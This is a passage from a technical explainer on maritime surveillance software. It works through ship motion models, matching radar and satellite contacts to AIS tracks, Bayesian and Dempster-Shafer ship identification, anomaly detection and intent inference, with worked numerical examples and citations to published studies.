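Millefiori, Braca and Horn (2019), in *Pattern of life model parameterization for exploitation in Command and Control systems*, a Canadian defence report, estimated these values for several real ships. For the tanker Acadian, off Nova Scotia, the east–west recovery time comes to about 21 minutes. Putting the Acadian's values of σ and γ into both formulas, with an exactly known starting position and speed, gives these standard deviations:

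| Time since last report | Near-constant velocity | Mean-reverting velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.06 km | 0.05 km |
| 1 hour | 0.9 km | 0.4 km |
| 9 hours | 24 km | 1.5 km |
| 24 hours | 103 km | 2.5 km |

Several tests on real ships favour the mean-reverting model. Millefiori and Braca (2017) compared the two models on AIS, coastal radar and satellite radar data. Their paper, *Performance Assessment of Vessel Dynamic Models for Long-Term Prediction Using Heterogeneous Data*, reports that the mean-reverting one had considerable advantages. In the Canadian report, Millefiori and colleagues took eight ship tracks from the North Atlantic and the Great Lakes, thinned them until the positions were hours apart, and predicted the later positions from the first. Predictions up to 72 hours ahead were still close to the true positions, with error regions of 10 to 20 km. That test overstates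 the model's accuracy, because the team picked the tracks and estimated each ship's cruising velocity from the same track they then predicted.

They also tried the harder task of matching ships in a satellite radar image, taken off Madagascar in May 2016, to AIS reports. One of the AIS positions was about nine hours old. The mean-reverting model's error region contained only one ship, so the match was unambiguous, while the near-constant velocity model's region was larger than the entire image. However, the image contained only three ships, far fewer than in a busy waterway like the Singapore Strait.

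The mean-reverting model's main weakness is that it holds only while the ship keeps the same cruising velocity. If a tanker turns 15 degrees at the start of a nine-hour silence and carries on at 12 knots, it ends up 28 miles from where the software expects it. A search out to three standard deviations would reach 38 miles under the near-constant velocity model, enough to include the tanker, but only 2.5 miles under the mean-reverting model. The narrower region is most likely to miss the ships a navy most wants to find, because a ship that switched off its AIS to meet another may well turn as soon as it goes silent, while one that has merely sailed out of receiver range will probably stay on course.

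One remedy is to allow for turns where ships usually make them. Soldi and colleagues describe software that took 19,009 AIS tracks, found 162,662 points where ships changed speed or course, and reduced them to a network of 99 junctions and 401 connecting legs. A tracker can then keep a probability for each leg the ship might be following, and search several small areas instead of one. *Deep Learning Methods for Vessel Trajectory Prediction based on Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) describes neural networks that learn typical movements from past AIS data. Neither approach would help much with a tanker heading for a patch of sea that ships don't normally visit.

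### Which ship is the tanker?

Software first rules out contacts that are too far from a track's predicted position. It divides the gap between the contact and the prediction by the expected standard deviation of that gap, which gives the Mahalanobis distance, and drops contacts beyond a limit called the gate. A gate of three standard deviations keeps about 99% of the correct contacts when the errors follow a bell curve in two dimensions.

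The motion model determines how many other ships must be ruled out. In waters with one ship for every 50 square miles, a nine-hour gate under near-constant velocity, using the Acadian's figure in every direction, would cover about 4,600 square miles and contain about 92 other ships. Under the mean-reverting model, the gate covers about 19 square miles and would usually contain no other ship.

For the contacts inside the gate, Kropfreiter, Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *Track Coalescence and Repulsion in Multitarget Tracking*, set out the standard weights:

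weight of a contact = chance of detection × density of the prediction at the contact ÷ density of other traffic

weight of no match = 1 − chance of detection

The density of the prediction is the height of the bell curve at the contact's position. Dividing it by the density of other traffic makes the weight a likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the contact would be if it came from the tanker or from a passing ship.

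For example, a tanker whose AIS gave its length as 180 metres stops broadcasting. Some hours later, a satellite image shows ship A 1 nautical mile from the tanker's predicted position and ship B 4 nautical miles from it. The combined error of the prediction and the image has a standard deviation of 2 nautical miles along each axis. The satellite detects 90% of ships this size, and other traffic averages 0.02 ships per square nautical mile.

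At a distance d, the height of the curve is e^(−d² ÷ (2 × 2²)) ÷ (2π × 2²), which is 0.0398 × e^(−d² ÷ 8).

| | Ship A | Ship B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the curve | 0.0398 × e^(−1/8) = 0.0351 | 0.0398 × e^(−16/8) = 0.0054 | – |
| Weight | 0.9 × 0.0351 ÷ 0.02 = 1.58 | 0.9 × 0.0054 ÷ 0.02 = 0.24 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.10 |
| Probability (weight ÷ 1.92, the total) | 82% | 13% | 5% |

"Neither" means that the tanker is in the area but the satellite missed it, and A and B are both other ships.

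The image analysis then estimates the lengths of A and B at 120 and 185 metres, each with a standard deviation of 20 metres. The lengths of other ships in the area are spread evenly between 20 and 300 metres, so their probability density is 1 ÷ 280, or 0.00357 per metre. If a contact is the tanker, its measured length should follow a bell curve centred on 180 metres, with a peak of 0.0199 per metre.

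| | Ship A | Ship B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from 180 m | 60 m | 5 m | – |
| Density if it is the tanker | 0.0199 × e^(−4.5) = 0.00022 | 0.0199 × e^(−0.03) = 0.0193 | – |
| Likelihood ratio for length | 0.00022 ÷ 0.00357 = 0.062 | 0.0193 ÷ 0.00357 = 5.4 | 1 |
| New weight | 1.58 × 0.062 = 0.10 | 0.24 × 5.4 = 1.31 | 0.10 |
| Probability (weight ÷ 1.51, the total) | 6% | 87% | 7% |

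B goes from outsider to clear favourite, because A's length is three standard deviations too short.

The result depends heavily on the 20-metre error in measuring length. If the error were really 40 metres, A would still lead with 65%, against 30% for B. The calculation also relies on the length the ship broadcast, which is no more reliable than the rest of its AIS data if the crew has been falsifying it. The arithmetic is the same for any measured feature.

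### What each matching method keeps and throws away

Data association methods differ in what they do with probabilities like these once they have them.

A nearest-neighbour tracker matches each track to the closest contact. On position alone, it would put the tanker at A, with a margin of error as small as the satellite's, and keep no record of B. When the length measurements arrived, they would show a ship 60 metres shorter than the tanker, but there would be no stored alternative to switch to. A watchstander loses the same information by picking the most likely of three candidates. The method does, however, need little computation, and it is easy to check.

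Better versions match all the tracks and contacts together, so that they never assign one contact to two tracks. *NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind built to run aboard a ship. It compares the position, speed and course of every AIS target with those of every radar target, drops the pairs outside the gate, and finds the set of one-to-one pairings with the smallest total distance. The standard algorithm's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of ships, which is manageable for the few dozen around one vessel.

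Liu and colleagues prefer this to probabilistic methods, which they say are too sensitive to assumptions about errors and motion and perform markedly worse in crowded waters. The tanker example supports the claim about sensitivity, because changing the assumed length error reversed the answer. But their own distances use assumed standard deviations for position, speed and course, so a wrong figure can cause errors there too, and the user sees only a match, with no probability beside it.

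Probabilistic data association averages the possibilities. Suppose A is 1 mile north of the predicted position and B is 4 miles south, and the satellite's own error is negligible. If the software weighs A and B by position alone, the averaged track is about a third of a mile north of the prediction, where there is no ship. Its standard deviation along that line is 1.7 miles, so the track still reflects the uncertainty. The method keeps one position and one margin of error for each ship, but it doesn't record that there were two separate candidates.

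When several tracks compete for the same contacts, the software has to weigh whole combinations of matches. Suppose it is also tracking a freighter whose predicted position is exactly where ship A is, with a standard deviation of half a mile. The freighter's weight for A is 0.9 × 0.637 ÷ 0.02, or 28.6. On position alone, the likeliest combinations are:

- the tanker is B and the freighter is A: 0.24 × 28.6 = 6.9
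- the satellite missed the tanker and the freighter is A: 0.10 × 28.6 = 2.9
- the tanker is A and the satellite missed the freighter: 1.58 × 0.10 = 0.16

The chance that the tanker is A drops from 82% to under 2%, and the chance that it is B is now about 70%, although nobody has learned anything new about the tanker itself. This version is called joint probabilistic data association.

Its drawback is that the number of combinations grows very quickly. Two tracks and two contacts can combine in 7 ways, three and three in 34, and ten and ten in about 235 million. It also works poorly when ships sail close together. Each track takes in a share of the other's contacts, so the two estimates drift towards each other and may merge, which engineers call track coalescence.

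Multiple-hypothesis tracking delays the decision. The software keeps a list of complete explanations, such as "the tanker is A" and "the tanker is B", and maintains a separate track for each. Each new contact makes some explanations more probable and others less. In the tanker's case, the lengths could arrive a day later and still correct the match, because "the tanker is B" would still be on the list.

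The list of possible explanations grows with every ambiguous contact, so the software has to delete the unlikely ones. If it deletes the true one, it can't recover it. Most versions report the single most probable history, which distorts the tracks of close ships in the opposite direction. Suppose two ships are sailing side by side, one north of the other. Radar errors will sometimes put the northern ship's echo south of its neighbour's, but the most probable history usually assigns the more northerly echo to the northern track. The tracks therefore end up further apart than the ships are, an error engineers call track repulsion.

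Newman and Mitzel expect that showing users near-identical explanations of the reports would confuse them, so their software merges these explanations into groups first. Even when a program keeps several possible explanations, the watch officer may not see them all.

Message-passing methods, also called belief propagation, provide most of the benefit of weighing combinations without listing them. The software builds a network linking each track to every contact it might explain, then passes numbers along the links. In the freighter example, the number for contact A is 1 + 28.6 ÷ 0.10, or 287, which reflects how strongly the freighter's track accounts for that contact. Dividing the tanker's weight for A by 287 gives 0.0055, compared with 0.24 for B and 0.10 for no match, so the probability that A is the tanker is again under 2%. With more ships, the links form loops, and the software repeats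 the calculation until the numbers settle.

These methods save a lot of work by keeping a probability for each pairing of ship and contact, but not for each complete explanation. The probabilities are approximate in networks with loops. According to *A Scalable Algorithm for Tracking an Unknown Number of Targets* (Meyer, Braca and colleagues, 2016), the work needed for the best possible calculation grows exponentially with the number of sensors, ships and contacts. With the paper's method, doubling the sensors doubles the work and doubling the ships quadruples it. The method also estimates the probability that each ship exists, so it can start and drop tracks without separate rules.

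Kropfreiter and colleagues compared the three probabilistic approaches in four scenarios with simulated ships. Message passing produced no track repulsion and much less coalescence than joint probabilistic data association. Several of the researchers had helped develop message-passing trackers.

Soldi and colleagues tried message passing on real data from the sea off Malta. Over four days in September 2018, they combined satellite radar images with AIS messages that were at least five hours apart. The software followed one ship across the images and correctly identified it as the car carrier Gaia Leader. The software found no other ship under way in the area, so the trial shows that the method can combine two different kinds of data, but not that it can tell neighbouring ships apart.

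### A Markov model against a simple rule

Satellites can use a ship's radio and radar transmissions to locate it to within about a kilometre, but they can't tell which ship it is. *Pairing AIS with RF* (Grimm, Jongman and colleagues, November 2026) compared a nearest-neighbour rule with a more elaborate statistical model for deciding which AIS track each detection belonged to.

The companies that sell these radio-frequency (RF) detections don't publish them, so Grimm and colleagues simulated them. They started from about 222 million AIS messages sent by ships off the United States in January 2024, kept only cargo ships, removed implausible tracks and split the rest at gaps longer than about nine minutes. They then sampled 5,000 of the resulting tracks and generated 17,081 detections from them, three to four hours apart, each with a random error of 800 metres along each axis.

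Grimm and colleagues then discarded any track that had not come within 6 kilometres of the detection in the three hours before or after it. For 10,903 detections, this left only the correct track. The other 6,178 had two to nine candidates, usually two or three. The researchers used a fifth of these to tune their model and the remaining 4,942 to test it. Results for all 17,081 detections together make the model look much better than it is, because nearly two thirds of the detections had only one candidate.

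The model is a pair hidden Markov model, which biologists use to line up two genetic sequences. It steps through the AIS track and the RF detection together, and at each step it takes an AIS message alone, takes the detection alone, or pairs the two as the same ship at the same moment. Every step has a weight that depends on the gaps in time and distance, and a pairing gets no weight if the two are more than 120 seconds or 2 kilometres apart. For each track, the software adds up the weights of all possible paths, then picks the track with the highest total.

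This worked badly at first. A track may contain thousands of AIS messages but only one detection, so nearly all of the score came from steps between consecutive messages, which provide little information about the detection. Correcting for track length helped, but a log-odds score helped more. It subtracts the score that the same model gives when pairing is forbidden, leaving mostly the part that concerns the match.

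| Method | Correct match, several candidates | Dark-vessel test (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 41% | – |
| Nearest track, ignoring time | 63% | 0.65 |
| Markov model, corrected for length | 78% | 0.64 |
| Markov model, log-odds score | 86% | 0.85 |
| Nearest track, distance plus time | 90% | 0.90 |

The winning rule divides the distance to the track by 6 kilometres, divides the time difference by three hours, adds the two and picks the candidate with the smallest total. It needs no tuning and much less computing. It was right on 451 detections that the log-odds score got wrong, and wrong on 237 that the score got right.

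For the dark-vessel test, Grimm and colleagues removed all tracks for a fifth of the ships, which left 3,330 detections with no correct match. Their filter had already rejected 70% of these because no track was close enough, so the table covers the remaining 984. AUC is the chance that a detection with a true match scores better than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The study doesn't show that simple rules beat probability in general. Grimm and colleagues say the Markov score is not a true probability because its weights don't add up to one. More importantly, the simulated ships never stopped broadcasting for more than about nine minutes, so no method had to predict where a ship had gone. Even the two motion models make nearly the same predictions over ten minutes. A nearest-neighbour rule is hard to beat under those conditions, but it might do much worse with a tanker that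 hasn't broadcast for a day.

Grimm and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. The simulation had no missed detections or false alarms, and its errors were the same in every direction. They set the 120-second and 2-kilometre limits knowing how large the simulated errors were, which probably helped their model, and they introduced the log-odds score after seeing the first test results. The Markov model did worse in the comparison despite these advantages.

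### Combining data before the sensors discard it

All of these methods start from contacts, which a sensor's own software reports only when a signal exceeds a threshold. Each sensor's threshold is set fairly high to avoid swamping users with false alarms. A small wooden boat that gives a faint echo on radar and a faint smudge on an infrared camera may fall below both thresholds, leaving the fusion software with no contact to work with.

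Newman and Mitzel call their way around this upstream data fusion. A program close to each sensor, called a screener, examines the raw or nearly raw data with a much lower threshold and sends on every candidate, including a great many false ones. The fusion software then compares candidates across sensors and over time. A real boat should appear repeatedly in places that make sense for one moving object, while random noise should not. The software uses multiple-hypothesis tracking because it has to keep many doubtful explanations under consideration until the evidence builds up.

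They illustrate the gain with two identical sensors, each of which produces a number that is usually near 0 when there is only noise and near 3.16 when there is a target. All three arrangements below detect 80% of targets. Their formulas give these rates of false alarm:

- One sensor reports anything above 2.32. Noise alone sets it off about once in 100 looks.
- Both sensors must agree, with each threshold lowered to 1.91 to keep the same detection rate. False alarms fall to about one in 1,300.
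- The software adds the two numbers and reports a total above 5.13. False alarms fall to about one in 7,000.

If a boat scores 3.5 on one sensor and 1.8 on the other, software that requires both sensors to agree misses it, because 1.8 is under the threshold. Software that adds the scores gets 5.3, which is enough to report the boat. Adding the scores takes into account how strong each signal was, which the agreement rule ignores.

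Newman and Mitzel describe the last improvement as "nearly 100" times, although their formulas give about 70. They also call the illustration simplistic. It assumes that both sensors observe the same spot at the same moment and that their errors are independent. Two radars observing the same breaking wave would probably both report it. Sensors at sea also rarely observe the same spot simultaneously, so the software has to predict where a faint candidate will have moved by the time the next sensor covers the area, and the motion models add uncertainty to that prediction.

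The approach also requires more of the sensors' owners. Every type of sensor needs its own screener, built with detailed knowledge of that sensor's errors. A screener must report only what its own sensor measured. If it mixes in outside information, such as a chart or another sensor's track, the fusion software may count the same evidence twice.

Sending more candidates doesn't have to overload the communications link, because the screener runs on the aircraft or ship and transmits a short description of each candidate, with its measured error, instead of the raw data. This could suit the US Coast Guard, whose ship-to-shore links are limited. Headquarters would receive weak and conflicting evidence to weigh against other reports, instead of just the ship's conclusion.

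Most of the field experience comes from land. In demonstrations in 2004, 2006 and 2008, the Air Force programme behind the method looked for mobile ground targets, some of which used countermeasures, and Newman and Mitzel report high detection rates with very few false alarms. For ships, the laboratory ran a series of trials with real and simulated data and concluded that the method could strengthen existing tracks even in dense traffic, but it gives no detection or false-alarm figures for them. Tracking is also harder at sea because the areas are far larger, ships may be out of view for hours, and waves produce false echoes that move.

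## How software judges what a ship is and what it is doing

A track gives the watch a ship's position and course. The watch also wants to know which ship it is, whether it is behaving normally and what it is there to do. Each of these judgments needs more assumptions than the one before, though people often treat them as one.

To identify a ship, software needs a list of candidates and a record of how each one appears to each sensor. To judge whether the ship's behaviour is abnormal, it also needs a model of what ships of that type usually do in those waters, so a wrong identity can make ordinary behaviour look strange. To judge intent, it needs all of this plus data on how smugglers, saboteurs and honest crews behave and how many of each there are. Judgements of abnormality and intent are hard to check because abnormality has no agreed definition and services have few cases in which intent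 was confirmed.

The US Navy's own documents do not clearly separate detecting what a ship does from determining its intent. Its request for software to watch dense traffic, which G2Xchange reprints, lists "pattern of life" analysis among the methods "to determine the intent of these craft", but such analysis can only find departures from the usual. Similarly, Navy STP presents MSA-DARK as a way to work out "intent, relevance, and potential threats", but the algorithms it describes detect events. The Navy has put $13.5 million into the phase of that project meant to bring it into service.

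### Which ship it is

The military standard for identifying targets uses Bayes' rule. Bodenmüller explains the standard and Airbus Defence and Space's extension of it in *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*. Each sensor makes a declaration, such as "warship profile". The system looks up how often that sensor makes that declaration for each type of object, multiplies these likelihoods across the sensors, then applies a prior called the force mix ratio, the expected proportion of each type in the area.

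Suppose merchant ships outnumber warships by 50 to one, and three sources report on one contact. The figures are invented:

| Evidence | Probability if a warship | Probability if a merchant ship | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar image shows a warship-like profile | 70% | 5% | 14 |
| Receiver picks up a common civilian navigation radar | 30% | 80% | 0.375 |
| AIS gives a merchant ship's name | 40% | 98% | 0.41 |

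The ratios multiply to about 2.1, so the odds that the ship is a warship are 2.1 to 50, a probability of about 4%. The ship's length would add another ratio, as it did for the tanker, but only if it were measured from a different radar image than the profile, because blur in a single image would distort both.

The weakest figure in the table is the 40%, a guess about how often a warship would broadcast a false civilian identity. Bodenmüller also warns that the ship number in an AIS message is not an identity in the military sense. If a warship has no intelligence database on board, his system falls back on the three digits of that number that show the country of registration. The country of registration may reveal very little about who controls a shadow-fleet tanker.

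The system also warns the operator when sources disagree, for example when a ship type is very likely according to one source and very unlikely according to another. Finally, it proposes a label, which may not be the most probable identity because the system also considers how serious each possible mistake would be. If the navy considers it 50 times worse to label a warship "neutral" than to label a merchant ship "suspect", the system will propose "suspect" for this contact, although it is 96% likely to be a merchant ship.

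For the same reason, Bodenmüller prefers systems to send each other the likelihoods as well as the final label. A second ship that receives only "suspect" cannot tell whether the label came from an image, an AIS message or a cost table weighted toward caution.

### When two sensors disagree

A radio receiver often narrows a contact to several types of ship without favouring any of them. Bayes' rule has to divide the probability among those types, usually evenly. Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, can assign support to the whole group and leave some support unassigned. It then gives each possibility a belief, which is the support assigned to it so far, and a plausibility, which also includes support that could still turn out to belong to it.

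Suppose a contact is a warship, a tanker or a bulk carrier. The radar image puts 60% of its belief on "warship" and leaves 40% unassigned. The receiver puts 70% on "tanker or bulk carrier" and leaves 30% unassigned. Dempster's rule multiplies every pair:

- warship and unassigned: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for the warship
- unassigned and merchant: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for the two merchant types together
- unassigned and unassigned: 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 still unassigned
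- warship and merchant: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is a contradiction

The rule discards the contradictory belief and divides the rest by 0.58 so that it adds up to one. The simplest way to apply Bayes' rule to the same reports is to split each group's belief equally among its members and treat the results as likelihoods.

| | Dempster-Shafer belief | Dempster-Shafer plausibility | Bayes, three types equally common | Bayes, one warship to ten of each merchant type |
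|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warship | 31% | 52% | 38% | 6% |
| Tanker or bulk carrier | 48% | 69% | 62% | 94% |

The gap between 31% and 52% shows a watch officer how much uncertainty the sensors have left, whereas Bayes' rule gives a single figure that looks more certain than the evidence justifies. The last column matters most in practice, because knowing the local traffic changes the answer from 38% to 6%. Dempster-Shafer theory doesn't require a prior, although a user can add one as further evidence. An operator who leaves out the prior in busy commercial waters will misidentify far too many ships as warships.

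The theory's best-known difficulty arises when sources disagree more strongly. *Combining Multiple Types of Intelligence to Generate Probability Maps of Moving Targets* (Zlatsin, 2013), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives an example with two informants and three possible departure times for a boat. Both informants put 10% on the third time, but one puts 90% on the first and the other puts 90% on the second. Dempster's rule discards every pair of contradictory claims, which leaves the third time with 100%, though both informants thought it unlikely. A variant by Ronald Yager moves the discarded 99% to "unknown" and gives the third time only 1%.

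Bayes' rule gives the same absurd result from the same numbers, because each informant gave the other's favourite time a probability of zero. Avoiding zeros fixes this. If each informant moves one percentage point from his favourite to the time he had ruled out, Bayes' rule gives 32% for each favourite and 36% for the third time, which is a fair description of two people contradicting each other.

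The evidence is mixed on whether Bayesian or Dempster-Shafer methods identify targets better. Peri (2001), in *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion*, simulated four targets, each with two operating modes, for an aircraft identification project. With one way of assigning belief, the Bayesian classifier usually did better. With another, the two did equally well when the classifier's assumptions matched the targets, and the Dempster-Shafer version did slightly better when they didn't. The way belief was assigned seems to have mattered as much as the choice of theory. Peri notes that the Canadian Navy used Dempster-Shafer in its CANEWS 2 system, which warns of radar emissions. For surface ships, Bayes' rule looks like the better default, because a navy usually has some idea of what traffic to expect.

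### What counts as abnormal

Five kinds of abnormal behaviour recur in research on AIS data: leaving the usual route, unexpected AIS activity, arriving at a port unexpectedly, coming close to another vessel, and entering a forbidden zone. According to *Monitoring of Underwater Critical Infrastructures* (2023), researchers have concentrated on route departures and paid little attention to zone entry. Operators care about a slightly different list, and every item on it has lawful causes:

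| Sign | How software can detect it | Some lawful causes |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a usual route | Compare the track with routes learned from past traffic | Bad weather, a test voyage, a rescue |
| Missing a predicted position | Compare a new contact with a motion model | Engine trouble, new orders, slowing to arrive on time |
| AIS gap | Look for missing messages where a receiver should pick them up | Weak signal, interference, power failure, fear of pirates |
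| Loitering | Look for hours at low speed away from port | Waiting for a berth, fishing, changing fuel |
| Meeting at sea | Look for two slow tracks that stay close together | Refuelling, a legal cargo transfer, a tow |

Software needs outside information to judge why a ship's AIS signal has stopped. *Machine Learning-Assisted Anomaly Detection in Maritime Navigation Using AIS Data* (2020) uses the ship's distance from the receiver to help separate deliberate switch-offs from weak signals, and treats power failures as a separate category. A gap 100 miles from the receiver is weaker evidence of a deliberate switch-off than a gap right beside it. Distance can rule out a weak signal, but not other innocent explanations such as a power failure.

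Soldi and colleagues describe a statistical test, built on the mean-reverting motion model, for whether a ship that misses its predicted position has left its route. The software calculates how probable the contacts are if the ship kept to its route, and how probable they are under the best-fitting departure from it. If the ratio of the second probability to the first passes a threshold, the software reports a departure. The test can work across a gap in coverage by using the contacts on either side.

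Suppose the tanker goes silent for nine hours, stops for two of them and then carries on at 12 knots. It reappears 24 miles short of its predicted position. The expected error is about one mile, so the test would easily detect this. But the shortfall would be the same whether the crew spent the two hours transferring illegal oil or repairing a pump.

What counts as normal also depends on the ship. A trawler circling slowly is fishing, while a container ship doing the same has probably run into trouble. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) tested neural networks that learn to reproduce ordinary tracks and flag the ones they reproduce badly. The networks detected some kinds of anomaly significantly better when they took account of the type of vessel and its navigational status, such as under way or at anchor. If the crew has broadcast a false ship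 type, the software will apply the wrong standard.

### From training data to an alert

GeoTrackNet, a French system, illustrates the whole process. Nguyen, Vadaine and colleagues (2019) trained it on AIS messages received at Ushant, off the western tip of Brittany, where ships enter and leave the English Channel. Their main test used cargo ships and tankers from January to March 2017, a period with a total of more than 4.2 million messages.

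The team split tracks at gaps longer than two hours, filled in a position every ten minutes, and kept tracks lasting four to 24 hours. They trained the software on data up to 10 March, used the following ten days to set local standards, and tested it on the rest of the month.

The software sorts positions into bins of 0.01 degrees, speeds into bins of one knot and courses into bins of five degrees. At a junction where half the ships turn left and half turn right, the bins let it give a high probability to both turns and a low one to the course between them. Averaging the two turns would predict a course straight ahead, which no ship takes.

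A neural network estimates how probable each message is, given the ship's earlier messages. Nguyen and colleagues found that a single probability cut-off for the whole area flagged ships mainly in places where the network predicted badly, so they divided the sea into cells and marked a message as unusual if its probability fell in the lowest 10% for its cell.

One unusual message means little, since a tenth of them are unusual by definition. The software looks for stretches of track with too many, using this formula:

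expected false alarms = number of possible stretches × chance of at least k unusual messages out of n

A 24-hour track with 144 positions contains 10,440 possible stretches of consecutive positions. If six of the 12 positions in a two-hour stretch are unusual, the chance of that is about 0.00054. A day's track should therefore produce between five and six stretches this unusual by chance, so the software should ignore the stretch. If ten of the 12 are unusual, the expected number falls to about 0.00006, and the software raises an alert.

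This calculation assumes that unusual messages occur independently. A ship moving oddly at 02:00 will often still be moving oddly at 02:10, so the true number of false alarms may be higher. The researchers set the alert threshold by starting high and lowering it until they had fewer false positives without losing what they regarded as true detections. They had no record of confirmed anomalies, so they could not calculate an error rate.

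The software flagged 25 tracks, and specialists in AIS data judged only one to be a false alarm. That track was in waters that the Ushant station covered poorly, and the software stopped flagging it after further training that included satellite data. The specialists were judging whether the tracks were unusual, and did not establish that the other 24 ships were doing anything wrong.

Nguyen, Simonin and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Abnormal Vessel Behaviours from AIS data using GeoTrackNet*, investigated some alerts with help from experts at CLS, the satellite company where two of them worked. One cargo ship that had just been in the shipyard left Brest, turned round at sea and came back. It was most probably on a test voyage, though its track might have suggested a secret cargo transfer. Another ship slowed down because it was heading into a 30-knot wind. A third slowed briefly near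 the edge of an emission-control area, probably to change fuel.

These alerts can still be useful. A customs officer probably would not want to know that a ship has stopped its engine to change fuel, but a coastguard would, because the ship might fail to restart and drift into a traffic lane.

The system also missed ships that crossed the traffic lanes and entered the zone between them, because the network's training data contained too few examples. A simple rule that compares a ship's position with the chart can catch these ships, and the researchers recommend using the rule and the network together.

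Fishing boats were harder to judge. When the team included all types of vessel, the software flagged some boats that were just going out to fish, because it had been trained on too few similar tracks. Fishing patterns also changed completely between winter and summer, while cargo traffic changed little. A service would have to retrain the software as the seasons change, because an alert from last winter's model might reflect the change of season more than anything unusual about the boat.

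### Testing against invented anomalies

Researchers can score a detector more precisely if they create the anomalies themselves. Oliva, Tomei and Setola (2026), in *Geometry-Informed Maritime Anomaly Detection Using Probabilistic Roadmaps*, altered ship tracks in the Baltic, including some near undersea infrastructure, and trained a classifier to tell them from normal ones. It reached an AUC of 0.837, meaning it would rank an altered track above a normal one about 84% of the time. This shows that the classifier can recognise the changes the researchers made, but not how closely those changes resemble the track of a ship dragging an anchor over a cable.

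In *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies*, Hwang, Seo and colleagues (2026) explain that public AIS data rarely comes with labels, most recorded voyages end without incident, and a rare track is often unimportant. They therefore define three anomalies by equations: a sudden jump in position without a matching change in speed or course, an abrupt manoeuvre, and a near miss between two ships. These definitions make tests repeatable, but a detector that finds near misses, which are collision hazards, may be poor at finding two ships that meet quietly to transfer cargo.

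Better data may exist that outsiders can't see. According to *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026), much of the research has relied on restricted data from military or defence sources. Without that data, other teams cannot repeat the studies.

### What the ship is there to do

A Bayesian network is one way to infer a ship's intent from unusual behaviour. It is a diagram in which arrows run from each fact to the facts it affects. Each fact has a table giving its probability for every combination of the facts that point to it.

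The arrows matter because signs of smuggling tend to occur together. In the earlier example, one unlit boat was smuggling for every twenty that were fishing, and a meeting at sea was ten times more likely for a smuggler. Suppose the boats carry AIS, and smugglers switch it off on 50% of nights and fishermen on 10%, a ratio of five. Multiplying both ratios, as if the signs were independent, gives odds of 50 to 20 that an unlit boat showing both signs is smuggling, a probability of 71%.

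But boats that meet others far offshore may lose their signal anyway. If 60% of smugglers and 40% of fishermen have a signal gap on nights with a meeting, the gap multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The odds are then 15 to 20, a probability of 43%. An arrow from "meeting" to "gap" makes the software use this second calculation. Someone still has to supply the 60% and the 40%, usually an expert relying on judgment.

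*High-Level Information Fusion with Bayesian Semantics* describes a large version of this, which Costa, Laskey and colleagues built for the PROGNOS project, partly funded by the US Office of Naval Research. They used a probabilistic ontology, a formal description of the things in a subject (ships, people, organisations), how they relate to each other and how uncertain each relation is. Two retired Navy officers helped write the ontology.

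The ontology consists of fragments that the software copies for every ship in view and joins into one network. In the fragment for aggressive behaviour, for example, a report of propeller speed is evidence that the ship is changing speed, and the probability of a speed change depends on whether the ship is acting aggressively. A plan to bomb a port, which the software infers in another fragment, also affects the probability of aggression. Finally, the software estimates whether each vessel is a "ship of interest".

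This structure passes uncertainty from one step to the next. Costa and colleagues point out that sensor software often applies a cut-off and passes on the result as fact. If the cut-off is 85%, an 86% chance that a particular person is in a particular car is reported as fact. A network can use the 86% in the next step instead, so doubt about a ship's identity makes the judgment of its intent more doubtful too.

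Costa and colleagues could not obtain real data, so they wrote a simulation. It included commercial, fishing and pleasure boats, as well as suspicious ships that left their likely routes or met others in mid-ocean for no apparent reason. A simulated American destroyer had information on dozens of vessels but could check only a few. The team generated nine kinds of scenario, added errors to the reports, and asked the software about every ship within 60 nautical miles.

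They compared two versions of the calculation, one that kept quantities such as speed as continuous numbers and one that sorted them into categories:

| | Continuous version | Version with categories |
|---|---|---|
| Score when the ship really was of interest | 0.882 | 0.799 |
| Score when it was not | 0.894 | 0.784 |
| Slowest query | 6.4 seconds | 7.3 seconds |

Costa and colleagues treat higher scores as better, although the scoring formula they print gives lower scores to better forecasts. The scores are not percentages of correct answers, and are therefore hard to compare with results from any other system. Most queries in the study took a few seconds, which shows that software can run a network of this kind fast enough for use on watch.

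The simulated test provides almost no evidence about how well the software judges real intent. The same model generated the ships and interpreted them, so if the retired officers were wrong about how smugglers behave, the simulated smugglers would have behaved in the same wrong way and the scores would still have looked good. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that this makes robustness hard to assess. The test also compared only two ways of calculating, without comparing either to an analyst or a simpler rule.

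### Weighing a tip from an informant

Analysts' best evidence of intent often comes from people, who give vague times and sometimes lie. Zlatsin's thesis deals with this problem for Joint Interagency Task Force South, which the United States set up in 1989 to stop drug shipments from South America.

The model assumes one smuggling boat, a known route and a constant speed. The boat's position then depends only on when it left. If a radar detects a 30-knot boat 60 miles along the route at 16:00, it must have left at 14:00. A tip usually names several possible times. If an informant names k of the n possible times, and tips of that length are right with probability q, the software updates each time as follows:

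weight of a named time = prior × q ÷ k

weight of any other time = prior × (1 − q) ÷ (n − k)

Suppose a boat has four possible departure times, and an informant who is right 90% of the time names 20:00 and 22:00. A patrol aircraft then searches where the boat should be if it left at 20:00 and finds nothing. The aircraft's sensor misses 20% of boats and falsely reports one 5% of the time.

| Departure time | 20:00 | 22:00 | 00:00 | 02:00 |
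|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tip | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| After the tip | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| After the empty search | 14.7% | 69.8% | 7.8% | 7.8% |

The aircraft should now look for a boat that left at 22:00. A tip helps only if the informant does better than chance. An informant who named two of the four times at random would be right half the time, and putting q = 50% into the formula leaves all four times at 25%.

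The task force also has to estimate q. When it later learns whether a tip was true, the model adjusts the informant's record. One confirmed tip raises the estimate from 50% to 67% if the informant has almost no history, but only to 52% if the history is equivalent to 20 earlier tips, half of them true.

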